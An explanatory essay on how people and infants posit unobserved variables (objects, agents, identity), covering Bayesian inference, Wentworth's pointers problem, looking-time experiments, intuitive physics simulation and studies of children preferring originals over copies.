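# Intuitive theories and core knowledge: the hidden variables people posit and value

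## Latent variables, intuitive theories and core knowledge

An intuitive theory is an everyday, mostly untaught system of concepts and causal principles that people use to explain and predict events in one domain, such as the motion of objects or the behaviour of other people. Core knowledge is developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's term for a few early, automatic systems that represent objects, agents, places and some other things. She argues that these systems get children's learning started. Both ideas concern things that nobody sees. A child who looks for a ball under the sofa supposes that the ball still exists, and a child who explains that her brother wants the ball supposes a wish inside him. Psychologists study these suppositions to learn how the mind works, but the suppositions also matter to anyone trying to state what people value, because people care about many of the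 things they suppose, such as whether a friend is really happy or whether a ring is the one a grandmother wore.

### Latent variables and Bayes' rule

A latent variable is a quantity in a model of the world that no one observes directly, and that the person who holds the model infers from what they do observe. For example, an infection is a latent variable that a doctor might infer from a thermometer reading. To posit a variable is to include it in one's model, knowingly or not, whether or not anything real corresponds to it. A generative model describes how hidden causes produce observations. It can be used to predict observations from their causes, such as a fever from an infection. It can also be inverted to infer how likely a cause is from an observation, such as an infection from a fever.

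Bayesian inference performs the inversion with Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(d) is how probable the data are across all the hypotheses. P(h | d), the posterior, is the probability we should assign to the hypothesis after seeing the data.

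An owner might value her grandmother's ring at 100 and an identical copy at 20. Her valuation depends on which ring she has, and that variable is latent because she sees only gold and a stone and has to infer that the ring is her grandmother's. If a thief swaps it for an identical copy, nothing she will ever observe changes, but her utility, which measures how good things are by her own standards, drops by 80. If she thinks there is a 1% chance of such a swap, her expected utility is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 = 99.2. This is her estimate of her actual utility, which is either 100 or 20, though she will never learn which.

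Looking harder would not help her if the copy is perfect, because every observation is exactly as likely with the copy as with the original. The likelihoods cancel, and the probability of a swap stays at 1%. Suppose instead that the copy is careless, and a lens would reveal a faint engraving on the original 95% of the time but on the copy only 10% of the time. If she looks and finds no engraving, the probability of a swap rises to (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 15%, and her expected utility falls to about 87.7, even though the ring itself has not changed.

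### Values as functions of latent variables

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that human values in general have this form. He modelled a person as an agent who maximises expected utility and whose picture of the world is a network of causes and effects, most of them latent. The inputs to such a person's values are things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than patterns of light on the retina. Nor are the inputs complete descriptions of the world's particles, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The person also cares about the actual state of these things, so she wants other people to be happy and not merely to look happy to her.

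Wentworth listed three reasons an outsider, such as an AI system trying to help, may fail to identify such variables or their values. First, a variable may correspond to nothing in the physical world or in the outsider's own model. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts themselves to be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. Second, the person may never have estimated the variable. People can care about strangers they will never think of, because choosing between two actions takes only a guess at what those actions would change. Third, the person's data may not determine the variable's value, as with the swapped ring, or with a man who went missing ten years ago and whose fate is never discovered. The ghosts are the hardest case, because the stranger's happiness and the missing man's fate are at least facts, even if nobody has worked them out.

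As Wentworth stated it, the pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the environment or in another model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means here. He thought that some latent variables do correspond to something. For example, the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Examining one tree gives information about others, and an alien with a very different model could notice this too.

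His agent is a textbook idealisation with a fixed model, whereas real people revise theirs. But one consequence of the argument does not depend on that idealisation. If values are functions of variables in human models, physics alone cannot identify those variables, because they are a fact about human minds. Everyday behaviour is not enough to identify them either, because choices reflect a person's estimates and give no evidence about how she values things her choices never affect. An owner who cares about her ring's history and an owner who cares only about its looks will wear it, clean it and insure it in the same way until somebody offers them a swap. Which variables people posit, and which of those they value, is therefore an empirical question, and proposals for translating values from one model into another depend on the answer.

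### Core knowledge

The variables that infants already posit are a natural place to start, since nobody has taught them. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, listed six core systems and the abstract properties on which each one centres:

- places, with their distances and directions from one another;
- objects, which hold together, are solid and move along continuous paths;
- agents, who cause things to happen and act efficiently towards goals;
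- social beings, who share experiences and form lasting relationships;
- number, in the form of approximate quantities that can grow, shrink and combine;
- geometry, which she describes elsewhere in the précis as a system for the forms and functions of particular kinds of object, such as trees, and as the least studied of the six.

Spelke places core systems in a "middle ground between perception and belief". Like perception, they work automatically and unconsciously when someone attends to the relevant kind of thing. She also thinks they function at birth, which other researchers dispute. Like beliefs, they involve abstract concepts and support inferences about latent variables, which the senses cannot detect, such as the solidity of an object nobody has touched or the intention behind a movement. Intuitive theories are closer to belief. People can put parts of them into words and change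 them by reading a book, whereas Spelke holds that explicit beliefs do not affect core systems.

Her clearest illustration comes from navigation. Researchers hid an object in a rectangular room, then turned toddlers around with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings. The toddlers searched by the distances and directions of the walls and ignored a brightly coloured wall that could have shown them which corner was right, although children who had kept their bearings did use such landmarks. Adults used both the geometry and the landmarks. In a room with no landmarks, however, many adults reported guessing among all four corners, when they had searched only the corners that fitted the room's geometry. They had relied on a representation of the room's shape without knowing it, which is a problem for any attempt to learn what variables people posit by asking them.

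Before she reached the middle ground, Spelke proposed in 1988 that infants understand objects through a system of central thought, like the one adults use in explicit reasoning. She now calls that proposal wrong. Later work by Brian Scholl and others showed that adults still have the infants' system and use it unconsciously, and that when they use it, they face limits of attention and memory that do not constrain their conscious reasoning.

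Spelke favours a suggestion by the cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the core system for objects is a generative model resembling the physics engine of a video game. At each step, a physics engine takes the positions, sizes, masses and motions of a set of objects and calculates where they will be a moment later. An infant with such a model could run it forward to predict where a ball will come out from behind a screen, or invert it by Bayesian inference to infer the ball's weight or its position while out of sight. This remains a hypothesis. Spelke thinks a similar model may serve for agents, but knows of no detailed model for social beings.

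### Looking time as evidence

Infants cannot report what they expect, so researchers measure how long infants look at what they are shown. In a habituation experiment, the researcher shows one stimulus repeatedly until the infant's looking time falls to a preset level, then alternates that stimulus with a new one. Longer looking at the new stimulus shows that the infant can tell the two apart, but not what, if anything, the infant expected to happen.

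The violation-of-expectation method was an attempt to address that. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the 1985 experiment that launched it. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman habituated 5.5-month-olds to a screen that rotated through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then placed a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box. In the impossible event, it rotated the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full rotation, even though they had already habituated to that motion. The difference disappeared when the experimenters put the box out of the screen's path. The natural interpretation is that the infants represented the hidden box and expected it to stop the screen.

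Other experiments come closer to showing that infants posit hidden objects. A toy mouse moved back and forth behind a screen with a low window and never appeared in the window. Infants of 3.5 months showed little surprise, presumably because they inferred a second mouse. They looked longer if the experimenter had first lowered the screen to reveal one mouse alone, or one mouse and a panel too small to hide another, but not if the panel was large enough to hide a second mouse. Because this argument relies on infants not looking longer, a more direct test provides stronger evidence. Four-month-olds watched a rod pass behind two separate screens without crossing the gap between them. When the screens came down, the infants looked longer at one rod than at two.

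The method also detects false expectations. Margoni and colleagues report that 7.5-month-olds looked longer when a box stayed balanced on a narrow support under the middle third of its base, though a box can balance this way. At that age, infants expect a box to fall unless at least half its base is supported.

Infants look longer at events that violate their expectations, and this effect appears to be more than a response to visual novelty. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of physical and psychological expectations, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They measured the violation effect as looking time at the unexpected event minus looking time at the expected one, and the novelty effect as looking time at the expected event minus looking time at the last habituation or familiarisation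 trial. The violation effect was about 2.1 seconds (a standardised difference of 0.29), and the novelty effect was 1.7 seconds (0.24). Infants who habituated faster showed a larger novelty effect but not a larger violation effect, and the violation effect shrank with age while the novelty effect did not. These differences are hard to explain if a single process of visual attention produces both effects.

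The effect is small, though. Tests for publication bias gave conflicting results, and correcting for bias reduced the violation effect to between 0.17 and 0.23. The average study had 25 infants, so few that a study could miss an effect of that size or overestimate it.

Markus Paulus argues for abandoning the method in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (2022), which ranks four looking-time methods by how many assumptions each one needs. Simple preference between two pictures needs the fewest, and violation of expectation needs the most because the researcher must assume which features of a busy scene the infant attends to and what counts as novel or familiar in it. Infants also sometimes prefer the familiar stimulus, particularly when they have not finished taking it in. Such a preference would make them look longer at the full rotation of the screen even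 if they were not thinking about the box. The control with the box out of the way answers that objection for this experiment, but not for all others. The team planning *ManyBabies 5*, a large-scale test of when infants switch from preferring familiar stimuli to preferring novel ones, wrote before collecting data that the causes of these preferences are poorly understood.

In a reply to critics, Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended the validity of the looking-time method, partly on the grounds that other measures often agree with it. Sometimes another measure does better. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that 6-month-olds looked longer both at a new object and at an object that someone had covertly switched for another. Total looking time did not distinguish the two cases, but social looking (glances at other people) was more frequent after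 the switch.

Pupil size has been less helpful. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) showed 9- to 10-month-olds sequences of still pictures with expected or unexpected endings in four domains (action, cohesion, number and solidity). In the preregistered analysis, the infants' pupils dilated no more to unexpected endings than to expected ones in any domain. Looking times did not differ either. The researchers then ran 3,058 versions of the pupil analysis, and 6.5% of them gave the predicted effect. Randomly shuffled data gave slightly fewer significant results, which leaves room for a very weak effect.

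Only 21 of the 65 infants tested supplied enough usable data, fewer than the 30 the team had planned for. Each ending stayed on the screen for five seconds, which may have been too short for looking times to differ between endings. Since the same pictures had produced a difference in brain activity in a partly overlapping group of infants, the result is stronger evidence against using pupil responses as a measure at this age than against infants having the expectations. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, had likewise found no pupil response to violations involving hidden objects at 10 months, though they found one at 18 months. But they took the missing response as a reason to doubt that younger infants represent hidden objects automatically.

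Null results are hard to interpret. Margoni and colleagues give many reasons why an infant who has an expectation might not show it, including fatigue, events that move too fast and too many practice trials. Each is plausible, but a researcher who can choose among them after seeing the data can defend almost any claim about infants. This is a good reason to fix the design and analysis in advance.

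### Four tests for a posited variable

Looking times mainly provide evidence about whether people posit a latent variable. This evidence is good when behaviour changes with the hidden variable while the visible scene stays nearly the same, as it did with the panel that could or could not hide a mouse.

Whether people value the variable is a separate question. An infant who stares at a screen passing through a box has not shown that it wants the box to survive. To test for value, researchers have to hold appearances fixed, change the hidden variable and check whether preferences change with it. If the owner would accept the copy only with compensation worth 80, she values the original for being the original, provided that resale price and her relatives' good opinion do not explain her preference.

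The third test is stability across age and culture, because a variable that only some people posit, or that people posit only at some ages, is a poor guide to human values in general. Most of the infants in the studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled probably came from predominantly White populations in North America and Western Europe. Researchers have used the violation-of-expectation method in a Salar community in northwest China and a Shuar community in Ecuador, but such comparisons are few. It is also unclear how stable these variables are within one person. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025), adults and 4- to 6-year-olds watched a few on-screen events that violated a principle, such as solid objects passing through each other, and could then set that principle aside when predicting new events. The participants gave deliberate answers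 about a computer display, so it is unclear whether their automatic expectations also shifted.

The last test is whether the variable corresponds to anything real. Psychology alone cannot settle this, since we need physics to establish that the balanced box will stay up and biology to establish what trees have in common. Failing this test does not change the results of the others. People who posit ghosts and care about the ghosts' happiness go on caring about it whether or not ghosts exist.

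## Objects and the forces that move them

The objects that infants posit are simpler than the ones adults talk about. On the account that Spelke and others developed, infants expect an inanimate object to follow four principles:

- cohesion: its parts stay connected and move together;
- continuity: it goes on existing when nobody can see it, and it moves along an unbroken path;
- solidity: it cannot pass through another solid object;
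- contact: it changes another object's motion only by touching it.

Shape, colour and kind are missing from this list, although adults rely on them constantly. An adult who sees the top and bottom of a cello on either side of a musician fills in the rest from knowing what cellos look like. Young infants notice such features but make little use of them to work out what is hidden. Spelke reports that even at 10 months, infants who watch a toy duck and a shoe come out in turn from behind one screen do not seem to expect two objects there.

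### The occluded rod

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) asked when infants treat two visible surfaces as the ends of one object. They showed 4-month-olds a black rod sliding from side to side behind a block that always hid its centre. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and showed a complete rod and a broken one in turn. The broken rod had a gap where the block had been, so it should have looked new to an infant who had taken the original rod to be whole.

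Compared with the last habituation trial, the infants looked 0.6 seconds longer at the complete rod and 32.2 seconds longer at the broken rod. Infants in a comparison group had first watched the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still. They looked about equally at both test rods, so the broken rod was not simply more interesting. Kellman and Spelke then varied the first display to find out which cue mattered.

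| What infants watched first | Extra looking at the complete figure | Extra looking at the broken figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 s | 32.2 s |
| Still rod behind a still block | 3.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 s | 11.7 s |
| Still triangle behind a still block | 3.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Black rod above the block and red polygon below, moving together | 5.4 s | 19.6 s |

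Infants treated the two ends as connected only when the ends moved together behind a still block. A shared colour, aligned edges and a simple shape were not enough without that movement. When the ends did move together, infants connected even a rod and a speckled red polygon. These results count against the Gestalt psychologists' view that perception favours simple, regular shapes from the start. They also count against Jean Piaget's view that infants learn to perceive whole objects by acting on them, since 4-month-olds have had little practice handling objects.

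Infants who saw the still rod did not conclude that it was broken, either. In a further experiment, they looked longer at two rod pieces with a gap so wide that parts they had seen were missing. They apparently saw the rod continue behind the block but did not decide how it continued, much as adults have no definite impression of what is in a closed box.

Half the infants who saw the moving rod were actually looking at two aligned pieces, with the gap between them hidden behind the block. The two versions looked identical, so the connection the infants inferred was a latent variable, and half of them were wrong to infer it.

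Each group had only 16 infants, and the preference for the broken rod was clear only on the first pair of test trials. Infants also looked at the moving rod for longer than the still one before the test (173 seconds in total, against 74), which may have given them more time to work out its shape. Kellman and colleagues later tested infants in a moving chair, which separated the rod's own motion from the motion of its image across the eye. Infants treated the ends as connected when the rod itself moved through the room, even if its image stayed centred in their view, but not when the rod was still and its image moved only because they were moving. Newborns have also passed a version of the test, but only when the rod moved in rapid stroboscopic jumps.

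### Hidden solid objects

The rod's ends were always in view, but in the rotating-screen experiment the box was completely hidden, so the infants' surprise depended on both continuity and solidity.

In 1986, Renée Baillargeon tested whether infants also keep track of where a hidden object is. Infants of 6 and 8 months watched a toy car roll down a ramp, pass behind a screen and come out at the far end. The experimenter then raised the screen to show a box either on the car's track or just behind the track, lowered the screen and released the car again. The car came out as before in both cases, but infants looked longer when the box had been on the track. The car's visible motion was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the infants remembering where the box was and expecting it to block the car if it was on the track.

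### The intuitive physics engine

The four principles rule out some events, but they do not determine which of the remaining events are likely. Adults judge this all the time, for example when deciding whether a pile of dishes can take one more plate. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people make such judgments with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games.

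The engine stores the state of a scene, including the objects, friction and gravity, and updates it in small steps. People see positions imprecisely and cannot rule out a draught or a bump, so the engine runs several times from slightly different starting points. The spread of outcomes represents the person's uncertainty.

In the first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each tower was to fall. For a single tower, the model works like this:

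1. Start from the true position of each block and shift it at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side.
2. Add a small random force, about as strong as a light tap.
3. Run the mechanics forward and record the proportion of blocks that fall.
4. Repeat with new random shifts and forces, then average the proportions.

Suppose that in five runs 0, 2, 9, 10 and 9 of the ten blocks fall. The average proportion of fallen blocks is 30/50, or 0.6, so the model treats the tower as fairly unstable. An engine with perfect information would need only one run, in which the tower would either stand or fall.

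The noisy model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for the same engine without noise. For example, one delicately balanced tower would have stood, but it fell in almost every noisy run, and people rated it one of the least stable in the set. Learning during the experiment does not explain the fit, because people's ratings did not improve with practice and another ten people who received no feedback gave very similar ratings.

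Because the researchers had chosen the amount of noise to fit these ratings, the later experiments are a stricter test. With the same settings, the model came within 45 degrees of the direction people thought a tower would fall for 89% of towers. In another experiment, colour showed which blocks were heavier. A model that accounted for mass fitted people's ratings better than one that ignored it (0.80 against 0.63). Models based on visible features, such as a tower's height, did worse than simulation throughout. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgment draws on only about three to seven runs of the simulation.

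In those experiments, people knew which blocks were heavy. To infer an unknown mass, they would have to invert the engine. Suppose a tower contains a red block that is equally likely to be heavy or light, and that the tower stands in 80% of simulations if the block is heavy but in only 20% if it is light. Someone who sees the tower standing can apply Bayes' rule:

P(heavy | stands) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

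People can't see the block's weight, but they can infer something about it from how the tower behaves. Ullman and Tenenbaum suggest that infants make the same kind of inference.

### Errors that simulation should not produce

Many people mistakenly think that a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving, or that an object dropped from a plane will fall straight down, when it keeps the plane's forward motion. In the 1980s, Michael McCloskey and colleagues concluded that people hold an intuitive theory of motion that resembles physics before Newton. Battaglia and colleagues reply that most participants in the early studies answered correctly, and that people are often very accurate when they watch or handle moving objects instead of looking at diagrams.

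That reply does not cover a mistake that Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), in *Broken Physics*, found with moving scenes. Sixty people watched short clips of a pink sphere falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each clip stopped before the two could collide. On separate showings, participants estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, and the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is only one way the first can happen. Yet the average estimate was 44.7% for the second and 37.4% for the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

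Inaccurate physics cannot explain the fallacy. If someone simulates the scene ten times and counts outcomes, the runs with both a collision and a landing on the grass can't outnumber the runs with a landing on the grass. If they use fresh runs for each question, they may sometimes commit the fallacy by chance, but not on average. The gap was still about 7 percentage points when 180 more people answered one of three differently worded versions of the question. In three new kinds of scene, it ranged from 3.7 to 10.1 points.

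People also lose track of the objects themselves. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, showed 100 people unstable towers of ten blocks and asked which of four pictures showed the tower after it had collapsed. The three wrong pictures were impossible because they had missing blocks, an extra block, or blocks that had changed shape or colour. Although the original tower stayed on the screen, participants averaged only 6.33 correct answers out of 14, when guessing would give 3.5. They chose correctly 69% of the time when the wrong pictures lacked three blocks, but only about a third of the time when they had an extra block, which was no better than guessing. A physics engine must keep the same blocks throughout a collapse, since each block affects where the others land.

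In another of their experiments, people often misjudged which of two objects in separate chains of events would reach the ground first. This is weaker evidence against simulation, because the researchers designed the scenes so that the object that would land second seemed to be ahead when the clip stopped.

Simulation can also be wasteful. People can know that sand will stay inside a closed can when someone shakes it without working out how the grains collide. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, criticise the idea that people mostly reason by computing precise trajectories from accurate scientific theories. Battaglia and colleagues do not claim that people are that precise, and they accept that people may use simpler rules when simulation would take too long. But the more often people use simpler rules, the less the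 engine explains, unless there is also an account of when people use the engine.

### Simulating part of a scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) offer a partial explanation in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. They suggest that people mentally simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. People have to simulate the cannonball to judge whether it will hit the sphere, but they may leave it out if the question mentions only the sphere and the grass.

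Let H be a hit, G a landing on the grass and s the probability that someone simulates the cannonball when the question does not mention it. Her estimate of the chance that the sphere lands on the grass is then

P(G) = s × [P(H) × P(G | H) + P(no H) × P(G | no H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | no H)

Suppose a hit has a 90% chance, and the sphere has an 80% chance of landing on the grass after a hit but only a 10% chance otherwise. The chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The true chance of a landing on the grass, with or without a hit, is 73%. But if s is 0.87, the person estimates this chance as 0.87 × 0.73 + 0.13 × 0.10, or about 65%. She therefore rates the landing as less likely than the hit and the landing together, even though she makes no other mistake.

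The model predicts that the fallacy will disappear when the cannonball makes little difference, such as when the sphere is already falling towards the grass. Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 people and 15 scenes. Across all scenes, participants rated the combined outcome 5.9 points lower than the landing alone, as they should, but in the scenes most like the originals they rated it 9 points higher. With s at 0.87, the model fitted the differences between scenes with a correlation of 0.91.

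This explains when the fallacy occurs better than a general weakness with probabilities would. It is less direct evidence for a physics engine, because the model did not simulate anything. The researchers asked participants for their own estimates of P(H), P(G | H) and P(G | no H) and combined them with the formula. Someone who used rules of thumb to reach those estimates, and who sometimes forgot about the cannonball, would give the same answers. The data also cannot show whether everyone occasionally leaves out the cannonball or a few people regularly do.

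Partial simulation may explain other errors. A person who ignores the forward motion of an object dropped from a plane would expect it to fall straight down. Two-year-olds often fail to account for a barrier when they predict where a moving object will stop, even though much younger infants look longer when solid objects seem to pass through each other. Bass and colleagues suggest that young children may leave the barrier out of their simulations. The idea is harder to apply to one of the scenes in which Ludwin-Peery et al. found the fallacy, where people thought it more likely that a red block was heavy and the tower would stand than that the tower would stand. The red block was part of the tower, so leaving it out would have changed the structure they were judging.

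More recent work also divides the task between several processes. *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (2025) proposes that mental simulation has two parts, one that works out what objects do and one that renders how they look. If so, a person might predict a collapse without picturing the colours of the fallen blocks, which could explain some of the mistakes in the four-picture task. This division would not explain why people overlook an extra block, since the number of blocks affects the physics. In other experiments, people were asked to build towers that reached as far as possible over an edge. Simulation best explained their early moves, but visual rules of thumb explained more as the structures grew complicated. Under time pressure, people planned fewer steps ahead.

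On this evidence, people probably simulate simple scenes over short periods, but they do not keep a complete and consistent model of everything in front of them. They can therefore posit a hidden property such as weight and use it correctly in one judgment, then ignore it in the next.

### Bodies in everyday wants

When people want things, they often assume that the world contains bounded, lasting objects. Someone who wants her stolen bicycle back assumes that it still exists somewhere, and someone who wants a vase to survive a house move wants its parts to stay together. A description of the particles involved would not show which of them make up the bicycle. But the parts of a bicycle move together, so an observer who follows the front half can predict where the back half will be. An outsider with a different model of the world would therefore have good reason to draw the bicycle's boundary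 in the same place.

The experiments on infants and towers show that people posit hidden connections, solidity and weight, but do not test whether people value these properties. A hiker might discover that her walking stick is two pieces joined under the grip. If the join is as strong as solid wood, she may not mind, in which case she valued the connection only because it kept the stick from breaking. People probably value most mechanical properties this way. They want a shelf to be strong so that it will hold their books, and would accept any other property that held the books equally well.

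The concept of a body fails for things that do not hold together. In an experiment by Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Susan Carey and Andrea Solimando, 8-month-olds kept track of solid objects made to look like piles of sand, but not of real sand poured into piles. Adults can predict what such materials will do. Simulation models have matched their judgments of how much of a poured liquid will end up on each side of a divider, although the engine that Battaglia and colleagues used handles only rigid objects. But predicting where a liquid will go does not require keeping track of individual portions of it.

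A want can depend on whether an object is still the same one, and sometimes that question has no answer. If a heap of sand loses one grain at a time, no particular grain marks the point at which it stops being a heap. If a cloud splits and one half merges with another cloud, there may be no fact about which of the two remaining clouds is the original. Someone who wanted the original cloud to pass over her field could know where every droplet went and still not know whether she got her wish. The case of the swapped ring is different because there is a fact about which ring is the original, though the owner cannot discover it.

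Fortunately, people seldom want such things. When they want something of stuff, they usually care how much there is and where it is, such as enough water in the tank or no sand in the bed. A neighbour can repay a borrowed cup of sugar with any other cup of sugar, but should return the same ladder they borrowed.

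## Particular things and their copies

If a woman lends out her ladder and gets back another of the same model, she has the same kind of ladder but not the very same ladder. Philosophers call being the very same thing numerical identity. Appearance is not a reliable way to judge it, because two ladders can look identical, and a ladder can lose its paint and still be the one she bought.

To judge identity, people also need a concept of what counts as one thing, which philosophers call a sortal. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, give the example of a pack of cards. It contains 52 cards but four suits, so nobody can say how many things are in it without knowing what to count. Sortals also determine whether a thing survives a change. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly is still the same animal but no longer the same caterpillar. The most general sortal is "physical object", and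 people track objects by their locations and paths. A more specific sortal can lead people to a different judgment. When a crusher flattens a car, the metal stays in place, but at some point the car ceases to exist.

### The duck and the ball

Xu and Carey suspected that infants start with the general sortal and later acquire specific ones, such as duck and ball. They showed 10-month-olds a stage with one wide screen. A yellow toy duck came out on one side and went back, then a white foam ball did the same on the other side, and the two kept alternating. The experimenter then turned the screen aside to reveal either both toys or only one. The infants also saw a version with a red truck and a blue elephant. An adult would expect two toys in both versions.

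Infants usually look longer at two different toys than at one, which complicates the measurement. An infant who expected two toys might not look longer at one toy than at two, but her surprise at finding only one should cancel or reverse her usual preference. Xu and Carey measured that preference by turning the screen aside when no toys had come out from behind it.

| Age | What infants saw before the screen moved | Looking at one toy | Looking at two toys |
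|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | No toys came out | 8.3 s | 11.7 s |
| 10 months | Toys came out one at a time | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 10 months | Both toys came out together, then one at a time | 6.7 s | 6.8 s |
| 12 months | No toys came out | 8.1 s | 11.5 s |
| 12 months | Toys came out one at a time | 8.7 s | 7.7 s |

Seeing the toys one at a time barely changed 10-month-olds' preference for looking at two, but seeing them side by side for a few seconds removed it. Xu and Carey tested 12-month-olds with a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book, and found that they no longer needed to see the objects together. Only 4 of the 16 looked longer at two objects after watching them come out one at a time, compared with 13 of 16 in a new group of 10-month-olds.

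The younger infants had noticed that the toys differed. Those who saw a duck every time soon lost interest, but those who saw a duck and a ball in turn did not. They could also infer a second toy from location alone. In the two-screen test that 4-month-olds had passed, but with identical toys instead of a rod, 10-month-olds looked longer at one toy (9.3 seconds) than at two (7.5). Xu and Carey think that with a single screen, the infants didn't decide whether there was one toy or two. An adult who passes a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a similar leaf in the evening may not decide whether it was one leaf or two either.

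Some 10-month-olds did better. Ten whose parents thought they understood at least two of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book" looked equally long at one object and two, much as the older infants did. Learning a noun may help an infant form the sortal, or she may need the sortal before she can learn the noun. We can't tell which from only ten infants and their parents' guesses about the words they understood.

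The result also holds when the toys stay in view. In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu, Carey and Welch (1999) showed infants a toy duck on a car or a cup on a shoe. Ten-month-olds treated the pair as two objects only if one moved relative to the other, whereas 12-month-olds did so even without that movement.

### Easier tasks, younger infants

Several laboratories have replicated the failure at 9 to 10 months. Its meaning is less certain, because infants in this task must remember a long series of comings and goings and compare it with a new scene that has no screen. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, argued that infants failed because this comparison was difficult. They made a ball disappear behind one edge of a screen and a box appear at the other edge, and varied the width of the screen. A narrow screen could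 not have hidden both objects at once, so infants who inferred two objects should have found the event odd as it happened. Infants of 7.5 months looked for 16.5 seconds when the screen was too narrow and 11.6 seconds when it was wide enough. In *Object individuation in young infants* (1998), Wilcox and Baillargeon reported success with a similar task at 4.5 months.

They also simplified the original task. A box went behind the screen, a ball came out at the far side and stayed there, and the experimenter lowered the screen to show an empty space. Infants of about 9 months looked for 19.3 seconds, but only 11.4 seconds when a ball had gone in and a ball had come out. When the box started behind the screen, came out and went back before the ball appeared, infants looked for 12.9 seconds. These figures are rough because each group had only seven infants. Still, if one extra movement can hide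 the ability, failure in the longer task is weak evidence that infants lack it.

In *The emergence of kind-based object individuation in infancy* (2004), Xu, Carey and Quint, two of whom were on the original team, accepted that the 12-month limit was "untenable" but doubted that difficulty was the whole explanation. Nine-month-olds had passed the long task when the experimenter named each toy, even though the names gave them more to take in, and 10-month-olds had passed it when one of the objects was a doll's head. Xu and colleagues then gave 12-month-olds pairs of objects that differed in only one respect. The infants noticed when two tennis balls had different colours, but did not infer that there were two balls. They did no better when the objects differed in size, and differences in shape helped only if they marked a difference in kind.

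That is hard to reconcile with the simple account that infants use any difference they can see to count objects. According to Lin et al. (2024), infants take account of size in events with hidden objects by about 3.5 months, shape by 4.5, pattern by 7.5 and colour by 11.5. Infants may take account of a feature without treating it as evidence of a second object.

*Why Not Just Features?* (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer, 2020) questions whether such tasks show that infants represent individual objects at all. An infant who remembers something box-like going behind a screen, and then sees nothing box-like there, might look longer without having counted anything. This explanation works less well for identical toys behind two screens, because the toys have the same features. The evidence that infants use location to tell objects apart is therefore stronger than the evidence that they use kinds.

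### Tracking a thing and caring which one it is

Kaldy and Leslie (2005) distinguish individuation (detecting that there is a further object) from identification (working out which object it is). Caring which object it is goes beyond both. In a version of the duck-and-ball test that Xu and colleagues describe, 12-month-olds reached into a box, took out one toy and kept searching for the other. They evidently expected a second toy, but they might have been just as happy with a replica of it.

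An infant who follows an object's path can use it to predict how many toys are behind a screen and where they are. But someone who prefers her own blanket to a perfect copy must represent something that does not affect what she will see or feel, such as the fact that this blanket was on her bed last winter. She needs a latent variable for the blanket's history. A record of the blanket's path could serve as that variable if it lasted for years and included what happened along the way, whereas the infants in these experiments had to follow toys only for minutes. She could have a complete record and still not prefer one history to another. Offering people a perfect copy, as with the swapped ring, tests for that preference if they believe the copy is perfect and are not thinking of its resale price.

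### The copying machine

Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom offered children such copies in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). According to the University of Bristol's press release about the study, *Why children love their security blankets*, children aged 3 to 6 saw a scientific-looking machine that appeared to copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice slipped in replicas from behind.

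Children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a soft toy they slept with every night, than a copy of a favourite toy. A quarter refused to let a machine copy the attachment object, and most of the others wanted the original back. An ordinary toy's usefulness seems to carry over to its copy, as it would with a cup of sugar.

A child might, however, suspect that the machine could not copy a blanket's smell. Hood and Bloom's other experiment is less open to this objection, because it used a goblet the children had never owned. They told 6-year-olds that the goblet was special either because it was made of a precious metal or because it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children valued the silver goblet and its copy equally, but often valued the Queen's goblet above its copy. If the children had distrusted the machine, they should have valued both copies less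 than the originals.

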